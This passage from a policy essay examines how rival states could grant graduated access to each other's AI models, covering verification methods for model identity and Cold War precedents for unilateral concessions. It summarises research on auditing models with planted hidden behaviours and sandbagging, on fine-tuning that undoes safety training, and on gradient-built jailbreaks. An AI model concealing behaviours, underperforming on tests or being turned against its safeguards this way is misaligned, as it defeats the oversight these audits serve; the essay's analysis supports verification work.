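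A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion for hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour when triggered. A restricted form of fine-tuning worked on all seven. No tool did as well in AuditBench itself, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the screening removed nearly half the models. Deeper access can also help detect models that perform below their ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), fine-tuning was the most effective detection method the testers pursued, though it did not reliably distinguish such models from normal ones.

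Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a model was trained to suppress, which makes it both informative and dangerous for the host. Che and colleagues found that a single adjustment, using 64 examples, restored more than 25 percentage points of the suppressed knowledge for six of the eight methods. The only method that resisted fine-tuning well had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. A host has to assume that a visitor who can fine-tune its model can undo the model's safety training in an afternoon. Even if the retrained model never leaves the host's computers, the visitor could question it about weapons or hacking while claiming to test it, and take the answers home.

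The host can reduce that danger by running the visitor's test questions on the retrained model, returning only the scores and deleting the model afterwards. The visitor would learn whether the ability was there without receiving any instructions. But it would have to trust the host's scoring, so this method shares some of the weakness of a developer's own test report.

The visitor also reveals information. To test whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon, it must supply questions and reference answers that the host can read. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that such evaluations involve sensitive national security information that could leak to the other side. A visiting team from a nuclear weapons laboratory would reveal which facts it considers decisive. The team might protect those facts by choosing a weaker test, but then the host would have taken the risk of step 3 for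 a poor evaluation.

### Step 4: what internals add

Casper and colleagues expected access to a model's internals to help auditors most, but the evidence so far is disappointing for finding hidden behaviour. Besides query tools, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five tools that read or change a model's activations. One translated activations into plain descriptions, and another pushed them in a direction associated with confessing. On the easiest group of models, success with these tools averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for ordinary chat. On models that had learned from example conversations, it stayed at around 34 percent. A tool that pushed activations towards honesty lowered success on every kind of model, to 22.3 percent overall.

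Some tools produced accurate clues, but the agent used the tools too rarely, could not separate useful results from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct guess. Better investigators, human or AI, might learn more from the same access. AuditBench also tested only one task, the discovery of planted behaviours, and none of its tools involved fine-tuning. Still, a visitor choosing in 2026 between reading activations and retraining the model would have better experimental support for retraining. The running schedule puts retraining first, so its last step may give away more and teach the visitor less.

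Activations may be more useful for finding weaknesses. A visitor with gradients can calculate which change to an input will do most to make the model fail, while a visitor with only queries has to search for it. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who developed them on open models and then found that they also worked on the closed ones. A visitor with gradients from the host's own model could develop attacks on it directly. If the host's army or power companies used the model, the visitor could take home a working attack on them as a single line of text. Keeping the weights on the premises would not prevent this, so the parties would also have to agree on who may keep the successful attacks.

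Sharing a small part of a model's weights is unlikely to do much harm, according to Casper and colleagues. But they warn that some other internal data, such as weights multiplied by the activations that feed into them, could let a visitor reconstruct weights it never saw. A rule that "no weights may leave" is therefore too simple, and the host has to examine each kind of measurement before releasing it.

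In the mild form of step 4, the model stays on the host's machines. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement for this that would suit rivals well. Auditors get complete access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and then send the finished tests to run on the real one. The visitor can make its mistakes on a model of no value, and the host can read each test before it runs.

### Which kinds of cooperation leak least

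Joint work that does not involve opening a model carries smaller risks. Siddiqui and colleagues favour joint work on verification research and protocols. They judged shared infrastructure and evaluations harder for rivals, but did not advise against trying them.

Protocols leak little because they mostly contain what both sides already know, and drafting them involves no contact with an AI system. Exchanging testing methods at step 0 reveals similarly little, provided the parties leave out methods that depend on secrets. Verification research usually confirms a claim about a model without uncovering anything new about its abilities. However, a state that helps design an inspection tool could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find faults.

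In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. It could do this because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A host could similarly limit the precision of output probabilities by showing them to two decimal places instead of ten.

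Under equal access, the leading state would give away more, because its rival could learn more from the stronger model. If each side were offered 100,000 queries, the leader might insist on a lower cap for its rival or on deeper access to the rival's model in return.

### Depth is not a reliable measure of cost

The evidence on distillation suggests that a host doesn't always give away more at a deeper step. The table compares two imaginary visits, one using the volume that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax and the other using invented terms.

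| Term | Remote visit | Supervised visit |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Step 1, queries | Step 4, activations and gradients |
| Volume | 13 million exchanges | 200 tests |
| Duration | Several months | Six hours |
| Place | The visitor's own offices | A closed room at the host's data centre |
| What the visitor keeps | Every answer | A page of scores that the host has checked |

Assuming 500 tokens per exchange, the remote visitor would leave with 6.5 billion tokens of training material, compared with a page for the supervised visitor. In an ordinary week, the remote visit would give away far more, even though it involves only the shallowest form of access to the model.

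The worst case is more severe for a supervised visit than for query access, because a visitor could smuggle out the whole model, while no number of queries yields an exact copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Which is more dangerous overall depends on how well the host can search people and isolate its machines. A host that doubts its own security has good reason to keep to the usual order.

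Deeper access can also reduce the number of queries a visitor needs. With 128 examples, Che and colleagues brought out knowledge that extensive searches for inputs had missed, and their tampering methods needed less computation than the best input attacks. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries can sometimes make up for shallower access. A company loses little by granting its auditor extra queries, but a rival can also use them as training data. A host that refuses a supervised test of its model's internals and offers a million more queries instead may therefore give away more than the test would have.

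A schedule therefore needs separate limits on volume, duration and place at every step. The volume limit works best if it is set separately for each subject, since a visitor testing for biological risks doesn't need 50,000 programming answers. The duration limit has to apply to a named version of a model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A six-month right to query "the host's best model" would give a visitor the same opportunity each time the host released a better one.

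Testing on the host's premises makes it harder for the visitor to copy the model, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that inspectors in a data centre could gather detailed information about its hardware and security systems. The visitor also has to rely on its rival's machines to run its tests. A neutral building with equipment that both sides have examined might suit them better, though the host would then have to move its model weights there.

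With these limits, negotiators can change the size of a step without changing its depth. For example, they could schedule two hundred supervised tests on activations before granting any open-ended right to query.

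## Checking that the model and its use are as declared

Limits on volume, duration and place protect a host only if it can tell when a visitor breaks them. The visitor, in turn, needs to check that the host has loaded the model it really uses and is not hiding a stronger one. These three checks are separate, and a tool that works for one may not work for the others.

### Comparing answers at step 1

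A visitor at step 1 is much like a customer of an AI service. A company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly answering some requests with a smaller one, and the customer sees only text. Most research on checking a model's identity deals with this kind of fraud.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. It compares a suspect service with a reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs:

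1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from both sources, cutting each answer off at 50 tokens.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference set (R), pairs within the suspect set (S) and mixed pairs (M), then compute D = R + S − 2M.
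5. Work out which values of D arise by chance when both sets come from the reference, and raise an alarm if the real D is larger than 95 percent of them.

In an invented example, two answers from the same source agree at 12 of the 50 positions on average. If mixed pairs also agree at 12, D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and nothing looks wrong. If mixed pairs agree at only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

In simulations on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 percent, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 of them, for less than $1 each. A visitor could repeat the test to catch more substitutions. At that detection rate, three independent runs would all miss a substitution only about 1 percent of the time. But an honest host would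 face a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm, which is a serious drawback if an alarm can halt the schedule.

A dishonest host may escape detection by replacing only some of the model's answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the test for substitution did no better than chance when answers from a compressed version of the model made up 20 percent of the total.

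Two methods from 2026 cope better with mixtures. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, runs each answer through the auditor's own copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable the answer was. An honest host's settings shift the whole batch a little, so the method corrects for that shift and counts the answers that still stand out. With one answer in ten coming from another model, it raised the alarm at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. (An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues never did so in the settings where the researchers compared the two.)

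It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. This is worrying for an access schedule because, while a company cheating its customers wants a cheap substitute, a state hiding a capability would probably choose a close relative of the real model, perhaps an earlier version or a copy with extra safety training.

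*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for model substitution without access to the weights. The method finds obscure factual questions that a model answers the same way every time, including some it always gets wrong in the same way, and then checks whether the suspect service gives the same answers. It caught all 155 substitutions tried among 16 commercial services. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution, or in 30 more with altered settings, though zero in 46 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. A copy might well pass if its host had trained dangerous knowledge out of it but left its recall of obscure facts intact.

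| Method | What the checker needs | Models tried | Detection | False alarms | Cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens | Sample answers from a reference | Up to 70 billion weights | Median 77% for full replacement | 5% | Under $1 |
| Improbable answers | The claimed model's weights | 27 and 31 billion weights | Median 99% when 1 answer in 10 is replaced, but 0% in one setting | At most 6.9% | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one AI chip |
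| Obscure facts | A trusted reference service | 16 commercial services | 155 of 155 full replacements; 95% in simulations with 15% replaced | 0 of 46 | About $0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

The cost is trivial for a government, but each method needs a reference that the checker trusts. A customer can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. For a closed model, a visiting state has no source that the host doesn't control. If the model is on public sale, the visitor can open ordinary accounts and compare their answers with those from the test session. If only the host's army or its own researchers use the model, the visitor has no outside answers to compare, and the tests can show only that the model stayed the same between sessions.

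Cai and colleagues also point out that a cheating provider can recognise audit questions and send them to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues make their questions look ordinary for this reason, but don't claim their method is secure against a provider that recognises them all. A host state doesn't need to recognise the questions, because it knows which connection the evaluators are using.

### What output probabilities add

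Step 2 makes it much easier to notice a change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) ask a model for a single token, record the log-probabilities and compare their averages over time. They can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

Repeated readings of the model's output would suit a schedule that runs for months. The parties could agree on a few fixed prompts and take a reading at the start of every session, so a host that swapped the model between sessions would risk discovery at the next one. The host would reveal little about the model, since recovering its final layer takes thousands of varied readings. Negotiators could even move this one measurement forward to step 1.

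Cai and colleagues likewise found log-probabilities a stronger signal than text. But the same model gives slightly different values on different chips and software, and the host can report false values or report the correct ones only during the audit. As with text, a match over time shows consistency, but not that the host uses this model for anything besides answering evaluators' queries.

### Recomputing sampled answers

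A stricter check is to run the model again and see whether it produces the same answer. This can work even though a language model picks its tokens partly at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who uses the same formula and seed gets the same numbers.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to check answers after the host has given them. In the earlier burglary request, "Sorry" had a logit of 5 and "Sure" a logit of 2. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. If the seed gives noise of 0.3 for "Sorry" and 4.1 for "Sure", the totals are 5.3 and 6.1, so the answer should begin with "Sure". A checker with the same weights and seed gets the same totals. If the host's answer began with "Sorry", the checker records a gap of 0.8.

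To check a whole answer, the checker runs the prompt and the answer through the model in one pass, computes the gap at every token and averages the gaps. Even an honest host produces small gaps because chips round numbers differently, so the checker first measures the usual gap on machines it trusts. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in runs by honest hosts.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on two models with 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting subtler changes took a few thousand tokens. Recomputation costs little, since models generate text for a few dollars per million tokens.

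An honest host's results differed more from the checker's when the checker used another type of chip, and with the largest model the smallest changes became hard to detect. Both types of chip in that comparison came from Nvidia, an American company. The differences might be larger still if a Chinese host ran its model on Chinese chips and the inspectors recomputed the results on American ones.

The method comes closer than the others to showing which model a host uses, because inspectors can pick answers from the host's ordinary traffic. Suppose they draw 300 answers at random from everything a data centre has sent out, and all 300 pass. If 1 percent of the traffic had come from another model, the chance of all 300 passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the traffic came from another model. This calculation holds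 only if they have a complete record of the traffic and the host can't prepare answers after learning which ones they will check.

Someone also has to hold the weights, so a check on ordinary answers, which seems to belong to step 1, depends on step 4. A sealed machine on the host's premises avoids this problem by holding the weights, repeating the calculation and reporting only "match" or "no match".

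In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for such a machine. It proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything about the secret numbers in it. But these proofs are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds for every token from a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparation. At 803 seconds per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take almost 19 days.

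### Commitments and secure hardware

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, so at step 3 comparing its text before and after training reveals little. The visitor has to know which model the training started from, and a cryptographic commitment can establish that.

Before testing begins, the host runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The host gives this string to the other party. Changing a single weight changes the whole string, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string, and the string reveals nothing useful about the weights. When testing starts, the parties hash the file on the test machine and compare the two strings. This is practical even for large models, since hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes.

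At step 3 they would hash the model before and after fine-tuning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more ambitious version, a tamper-proof record of changes that could show whether one model is a slightly altered version of another. This would help because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release.

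A matching hash proves that two files are the same, but not that the hash is genuine or that the file is the one producing the answers. To check those, the parties need attestation, in which a chip reports what it is running. The chip has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the code and weights it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key built in at the factory. The visitor checks the signature and compares the hash from the test with one from a data centre where the model is in everyday use. If they match, the same model is running in both places.

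The sealed area adds little computing overhead. Cai and colleagues tested it on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, running on one Nvidia H100 chip. It reduced the model's output by under 3 percent when the model handled 64 requests at once and by about 15 percent when the model handled one.

The feature may not stop a state, however. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a host state can keep the chip in its own building for as long as it likes. If its engineers extracted the secret key, they could sign any hash. In November 2024 the feature also worked only with a single chip, whereas a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Scher and Thiergart thought the method was nearly solved in theory, but estimated that it would take one to four years before states could rely on it.

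### What the visitor does

The host has the easier job at steps 1 and 2, because every query arrives on its own machines. It can enforce a cap by refusing any query beyond it, which requires no trust in the visitor. To settle disputes about what the visitor asked, both sides can keep a log and exchange its hash every evening, so that neither can change the record later without the other noticing.

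Neither tool can check what happens to the answers once they reach the visitor's country. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as a general problem with sharing knowledge, because the receiving state has no convincing way to show that it won't use what it has learned against the sender. They expect privacy-preserving tools to bring only marginal improvement in the next few years. At the first two steps, the host should therefore assume that the visitor will use every answer however suits it best, and set the cap accordingly.

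At steps 3 and 4 the host can do better by controlling what leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart discuss one arrangement in which a secure machine runs only code that both sides have approved. The visitor would write the test code, the host would read it, and the machine would check that its hash matched the approved version before running it. The weights and the test questions would both go in encrypted and only the results would come out, so the host wouldn't see the questions and the visitor wouldn't see the model.

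The visitor could hide instructions in its code that encode secrets in those results. Two hundred scores with ten digits each can carry about 830 bytes, which is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights but enough for a line of text that breaks the model's safeguards. If the machine reports only pass or fail, 200 results carry 25 bytes, or about 25 characters. A host worried about attacks on its model should therefore insist on coarse results, even where the weights cannot be stolen.

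Requiring the host to approve code in advance also limits the visitor, because a good evaluator follows up surprises and a pre-approved test can't change direction halfway through. For work that involves fine-tuning or reading activations, Scher and Thiergart think human inspectors in a secured data centre may be better, because specifying every permitted operation would be so complicated. In another context, they suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited communication with their home country. A secured room would rely on familiar precautions such as searches, cameras and a ban on personal devices, but these can't stop inspectors from remembering an idea about how to design a better model.

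### Equipment that neither side trusts

All the checks at the deeper steps run on a machine, and each side has reason to distrust one supplied by the other. The host's machine may report a false match, and the visitor's may contain a transmitter. Buying from a third party doesn't solve this, because most of the best AI chips are American designs, and Beijing would have to trust that no US agency had tampered with them.

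*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, describes ways to rely less on the AI chips themselves. One is to use a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it against what the host declared. Engineers from both countries would vet the tap, which is more realistic than vetting a whole AI chip because the tap's design can be simple and open. Some versions would fit existing data centres. Another way is to build small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and to repeat selected calculations there.

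Another proposal is to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, which might reveal a hidden circuit. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems.

Harack and colleagues similarly combine verification hardware in each data centre, built for a single narrow purpose, with a separate data centre that both states have inspected, perhaps in a neutral country, to run the sensitive calculations. The parties could also avoid sharing electronics. A splitter in a fibre-optic cable has no circuits to tamper with, so it could send identical copies of the traffic to a computer belonging to each side. If the two computers disagreed, the parties would know at once that one was faulty or rigged, though not which.

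For an access schedule, the jointly inspected machine could start small. To run 200 tests on one model, two states need a room with enough chips to hold the model, and they don't need to monitor a whole industry. That room is much less to inspect than the data centres Harack and colleagues have in mind.

### Models that the host does not declare

Suppose one host has only a model, M, and another has the same M plus a stronger model, N, in a locked building. A visitor at step 1 gets the same answers from both hosts. The output probabilities, fine-tuning results, activations and weights are also the same. Each observation is equally likely whether or not N exists, so by Bayes' rule the visit doesn't change the visitor's belief about whether N exists.

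A small exception is that M may carry traces of N, for instance if the host trained M on N's answers or if N's name appears in the training data. A visitor at step 4 might notice these traces, but finding none would prove nothing, since a host with something to hide would train M separately.

Deeper access can even make matters worse, because a visitor that spends a month examining M may be reassured without learning anything about the danger it cares about most. Evidence about N has to come from looking at the host's computers and people. Baker and colleagues split this search into two steps. Inspectors first account for everything that known data centres do, then look for data centres or large collections of chips that the host has concealed.

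The first task resembles bookkeeping. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose that inspectors confirm legitimate uses for 20.6 million of them, and that training a model like N takes 3 million. The missing million is too little for N. If the same amount goes missing every quarter, though, the host has enough within a year. (These figures are invented.)

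Inspectors could confirm declared uses by rerunning parts of the work, reading network taps or measuring electricity use. The amount of computation used would not always match the theoretical figure. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory but takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice, because chips repeat some calculations to save memory. They also warn that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and that a state could spread training over many small sites.

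They also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could keep fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send out text but far too slow for the constant exchange of gradients in a large training run. They judge this feasible within a year, though advances in distributed training could defeat it.

These methods target large training runs, which Baker and colleagues take to mean thousands of chips working for months. This leaves a gap for an access schedule, because a host could fine-tune the declared model to make it considerably more dangerous with a tiny fraction of that computing power. Accounting could perhaps rule out a secret new-generation model, but not a secret fine-tuned version of the current one.

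Scher and Thiergart would find hidden chips by tracking them from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips already in data centres and install cameras to make sure they stayed there. How quickly new chips reply to servers around the world could show where they are, as long as nobody extracted their secret keys.

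Intelligence agencies could help with these checks without the host's consent. If a country's companies or armed forces suddenly did things that its declared models could not, analysts might conclude that a stronger model was at work. But Scher and Thiergart note that cyber operations and AI research may be hard to detect in this way. A rival would have good reason to use its best secret model for both.

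People can also provide evidence, and Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Both are simple and have precedents. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 percent. Loyalty, fear and surveillance would lower the real figures, particularly in a state that punishes leaks severely. Fewer people would also need to know the secret if the government used AI to do more of its AI research.

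The wording of the schedule can reduce this problem. No inspector can confirm that a model is "the host's best", but inspectors could learn to confirm that it is the one running in a named data centre or behind a named public service. A schedule that uses the narrower claim commits the host to less, but the visiting state would know what it had not seen.

### Pilots in 2026

Some of this equipment now exists outside research papers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power measurement and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped, which would help a host confirm that nothing remains after a visitor's test.

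Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed on servers with H100 chips. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes what it finds, including failures. This is a good arrangement because the companies developing these tools have an interest in making them look promising. The announcement gives no results from either project, and neither is a test between rival states.

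| Tool | What it checks | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a public service | Model identity | Works today for models on sale |
| Query caps and shared logs | Visitor's conduct during tests | Work today |
| Hash of the weights | Model identity | Works today, given a machine that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Undeclared models | Available today, with unknown effect |
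| Attestation by secure chips | Model identity, visitor's conduct | On sale, but doubtful against a state |
| Recomputation with network taps | Model identity, declared computer use | Prototype |
| Jointly inspected data centre | Model identity, visitor's conduct | Design |
| Accounting for a country's AI chips | Undeclared models | Design |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Expanding a pilot on one rack into a system for thousands of chips would take much more work.

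Two governments that wanted to begin now could start step 1 with models already on public sale, because the visitor can check the host's claims through an ordinary account. Fine-tuning and access to model internals would have to wait until both sides had taken apart and examined the machine used for them.

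## Unilateral first moves under Kennedy and Gorbachev

Without waiting for an agreement, either government could let its rival's evaluators query a model that is already on sale. Supporters of GRIT think such a gesture can lead even a hostile state to reciprocate. Their main evidence comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders sometimes acted first and the other side followed.

In *Arms Control without Treaties*, Bunn and Holloway (1998) distinguish GRIT from two similar strategies. Suppose a state wants its rival to take nuclear warheads off its missiles. Under GRIT, it removes 50 of its own, says it will remove more, and invites the rival to take similar steps. Under tit-for-tat, it also removes 50, but goes no further until the rival has done something equivalent. Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 if the rival does the same.

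A graduated schedule of access is closest to conditional reciprocity, because each side knows what the other must do before the next step begins. GRIT's successes are therefore indirect evidence that a schedule could work. They can show that a rival sometimes answers restraint with restraint, which a schedule also depends on.

### Kennedy and the test ban of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union responded within days, according to Clinton St. Quarterly.

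| Date in 1963 | Move |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy announces the halt in atmospheric tests |
| 15 June | Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev orders a halt to the production of strategic bombers |
| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a "hotline" between them |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 10 October | The treaty takes effect |

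The two sides also made matching cuts in defence budgets, front-line troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons, as Matthew Bunn writes in *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013).

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed these months in a 1967 article, "The Kennedy Experiment". According to Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff's *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, he concluded that Kennedy's strategy worked, at least in the short run, because the Soviets responded in proportion to American proposals.

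Calling this an "experiment" overstates it, since nobody can say what Khrushchev would have done without the speech. It's also unclear how much Kennedy planned. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that the president had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bundy did not hear of GRIT until many years later.

The first move was also less unilateral than its reputation suggests. Kennedy's halt depended on other states' restraint, and he said in the same speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a test ban. This fits Bunn and Holloway's finding that in most cases in the history of arms control where one side's move led to cooperation, the two sides had held discussions before either acted.

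A rival explanation is that recent events had made both leaders want an agreement. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public fear of fallout alone probably would not have produced the treaty. The essay gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and to Khrushchev's political desperation. He needed to reduce the cost of the arms race and raise living standards at home. If this is right, Kennedy's speech might have achieved nothing a year earlier.

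The two governments' interests also overlapped on the treaty's terms. Goodby, a former American diplomat, writes that Western leaders had sometimes proposed halting atmospheric tests while negotiators worked out how to verify a ban on underground ones. Moscow had been wary of exempting underground tests, partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in them, but it had accepted the exemption by the summer of 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere and under the oceans but let both armed forces keep developing weapons through underground tests (Waging Nonviolence, 2013).

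The exemption for underground tests made the treaty easier to verify and meant that each side gave up less by signing. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

By autumn the exchange of gestures had slowed. Etzioni, whom Clinton St. Quarterly quotes at length, gave several reasons. The administration thought that hopes in the West were running too high, allies objected more and more bitterly, especially West Germany, and an election year was approaching. The Soviets had also begun to make offers of their own. Washington had to match moves it had not chosen, or lose some of the goodwill it had gained. (Bunn thinks Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.)

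A written schedule would solve the last of these problems, because neither side would have to respond to an unexpected offer. It would not solve the problems involving allies or elections. A president who let Chinese evaluators query an American model would have to defend the decision again at every step, and this would get harder as access deepened.

### Austria in 1955

The Soviet Union made a bigger concession in 1955 than any of the gestures of 1963. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had occupied Austria since 1945, and on 15 May that year their foreign ministers signed a treaty in Vienna that would end the occupation (Ferring, *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War*). Soviet troops would have to leave territory they had held for ten years.

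Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, draws on Osgood's work and uses the treaty to study how the superpowers avoided confrontations. She thinks scholars had neglected this subject because it seemed unthinkable that such bitter enemies could share interests.

The treaty is good evidence for GRIT in one respect. In April 1953, soon after Stalin's death, President Dwight Eisenhower publicly asked Moscow for deeds instead of words and named an Austrian treaty as one of them. When the Soviets signed, they passed a test that the Americans had set, which made the concession hard to dismiss as propaganda. Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva two months after the signing. A government that wants access to a rival's model could likewise say in advance which kind of access would change its mind.

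But Moscow got something in return for giving up its position in Austria. *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* (2012) describes a political bargain between Austrian and Soviet leaders in Moscow the month before the signing, and Austria became a neutral state. Knight, a historian of British policy in occupied Austria, adds that the treaty depended not only on the change in Soviet policy but also on American commitments having become less important to Austria.

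Knight's account also shows how easily two sides can miss a chance to agree. By 1949 Britain and Austria wanted a treaty, even one that made economic concessions to the Soviets, but the Americans worried about its strategic effects. By the time the Americans changed their minds, the Soviets had lost interest.

### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped all Soviet nuclear tests that August. The halt was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined it. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

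The political scientist Alexander George thought this moratorium had too many conditions attached to count as GRIT, according to Schneider and colleagues. That objection is fair for the original offer, but Gorbachev then kept the halt going for more than a year without a matching American move, which is close to what Osgood recommended. The episode is therefore a partial test of GRIT, and GRIT failed on the narrow question of whether the rival would match the move.

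Gorbachev's later concessions were larger. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which Moscow would give up its intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the United States would not deploy its own. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that some American officials thought the proposal was designed to fail. The Soviets would have had to remove 1,100 missiles in return for a promise about missiles that the Americans had not yet built. Gorbachev accepted the zero option, and in December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate these weapons.

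Gorbachev also offered deep cuts in strategic weapons and accepted limited research on Reagan's planned missile shield, according to Nogee's *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*. In December 1988 he announced that he would reduce the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops.

Scholars disagree about why he did this:

- Snyder (1988) writes that Gorbachev and his aides saw America as innately hostile, but thought restraint and concessions could make it less aggressive. This is nearly Osgood's own reasoning.
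- Nogee stresses domestic politics, since Gorbachev saw an arms agreement as essential to his reforms.
- The historian Kieninger describes the view of Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, that the path to the missile treaty had to begin with NATO's own deployments in 1983, because Moscow was not otherwise prepared to reduce its missiles.

All three motives could have led to the same concessions, so the concessions alone cannot show which of them mattered most.

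The American response was slow. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, thinks the Reagan administration meant to "pocket" the concessions without giving anything comparable in return, because it believed its toughness had produced them. In early 1989 the new George H. W. Bush administration was still proposing little more than the status quo.

Collins argued in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) that Gorbachev's moves resembled GRIT, though he may not have been following it consciously. Jason Ralph replied in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that GRIT did play a role, but that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Collins thinks the Americans hesitated because they doubted Gorbachev's aims, while Ralph thinks they doubted whether he could stay in power and carry out his plans.

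A first mover can use gestures that involve a sacrifice to reassure a rival that doubts its leader's aims. If the rival instead doubts that the leader will still be in charge next year, no gesture by that leader can remove that doubt. Model access has an advantage in this case because the visitor can take its results home before the government changes.

A concession is also a poor signal when the rival thinks it was forced. American officials who believed their own pressure had produced Gorbachev's concessions had reason to keep it up. Washington might respond the same way to a Chinese offer of access if it came just after new American restrictions on chips.

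Unmatched concessions can also do damage later. Collins links the American habit of taking concessions for granted to a Russian sense of betrayal in the 1990s, which pushed moderate politicians to oppose NATO's expansion and delay a further arms treaty. A rule that each step needs a matching move protects the leader who goes first from being accused at home of making concessions and getting nothing back.

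### The paired reductions of 1991

Bush announced major withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons on 27 September 1991, and Gorbachev followed on 5 October, with no treaty between them. Both promised to destroy their nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of their short-range ground-launched missiles, and to take short-range nuclear weapons off their ships.

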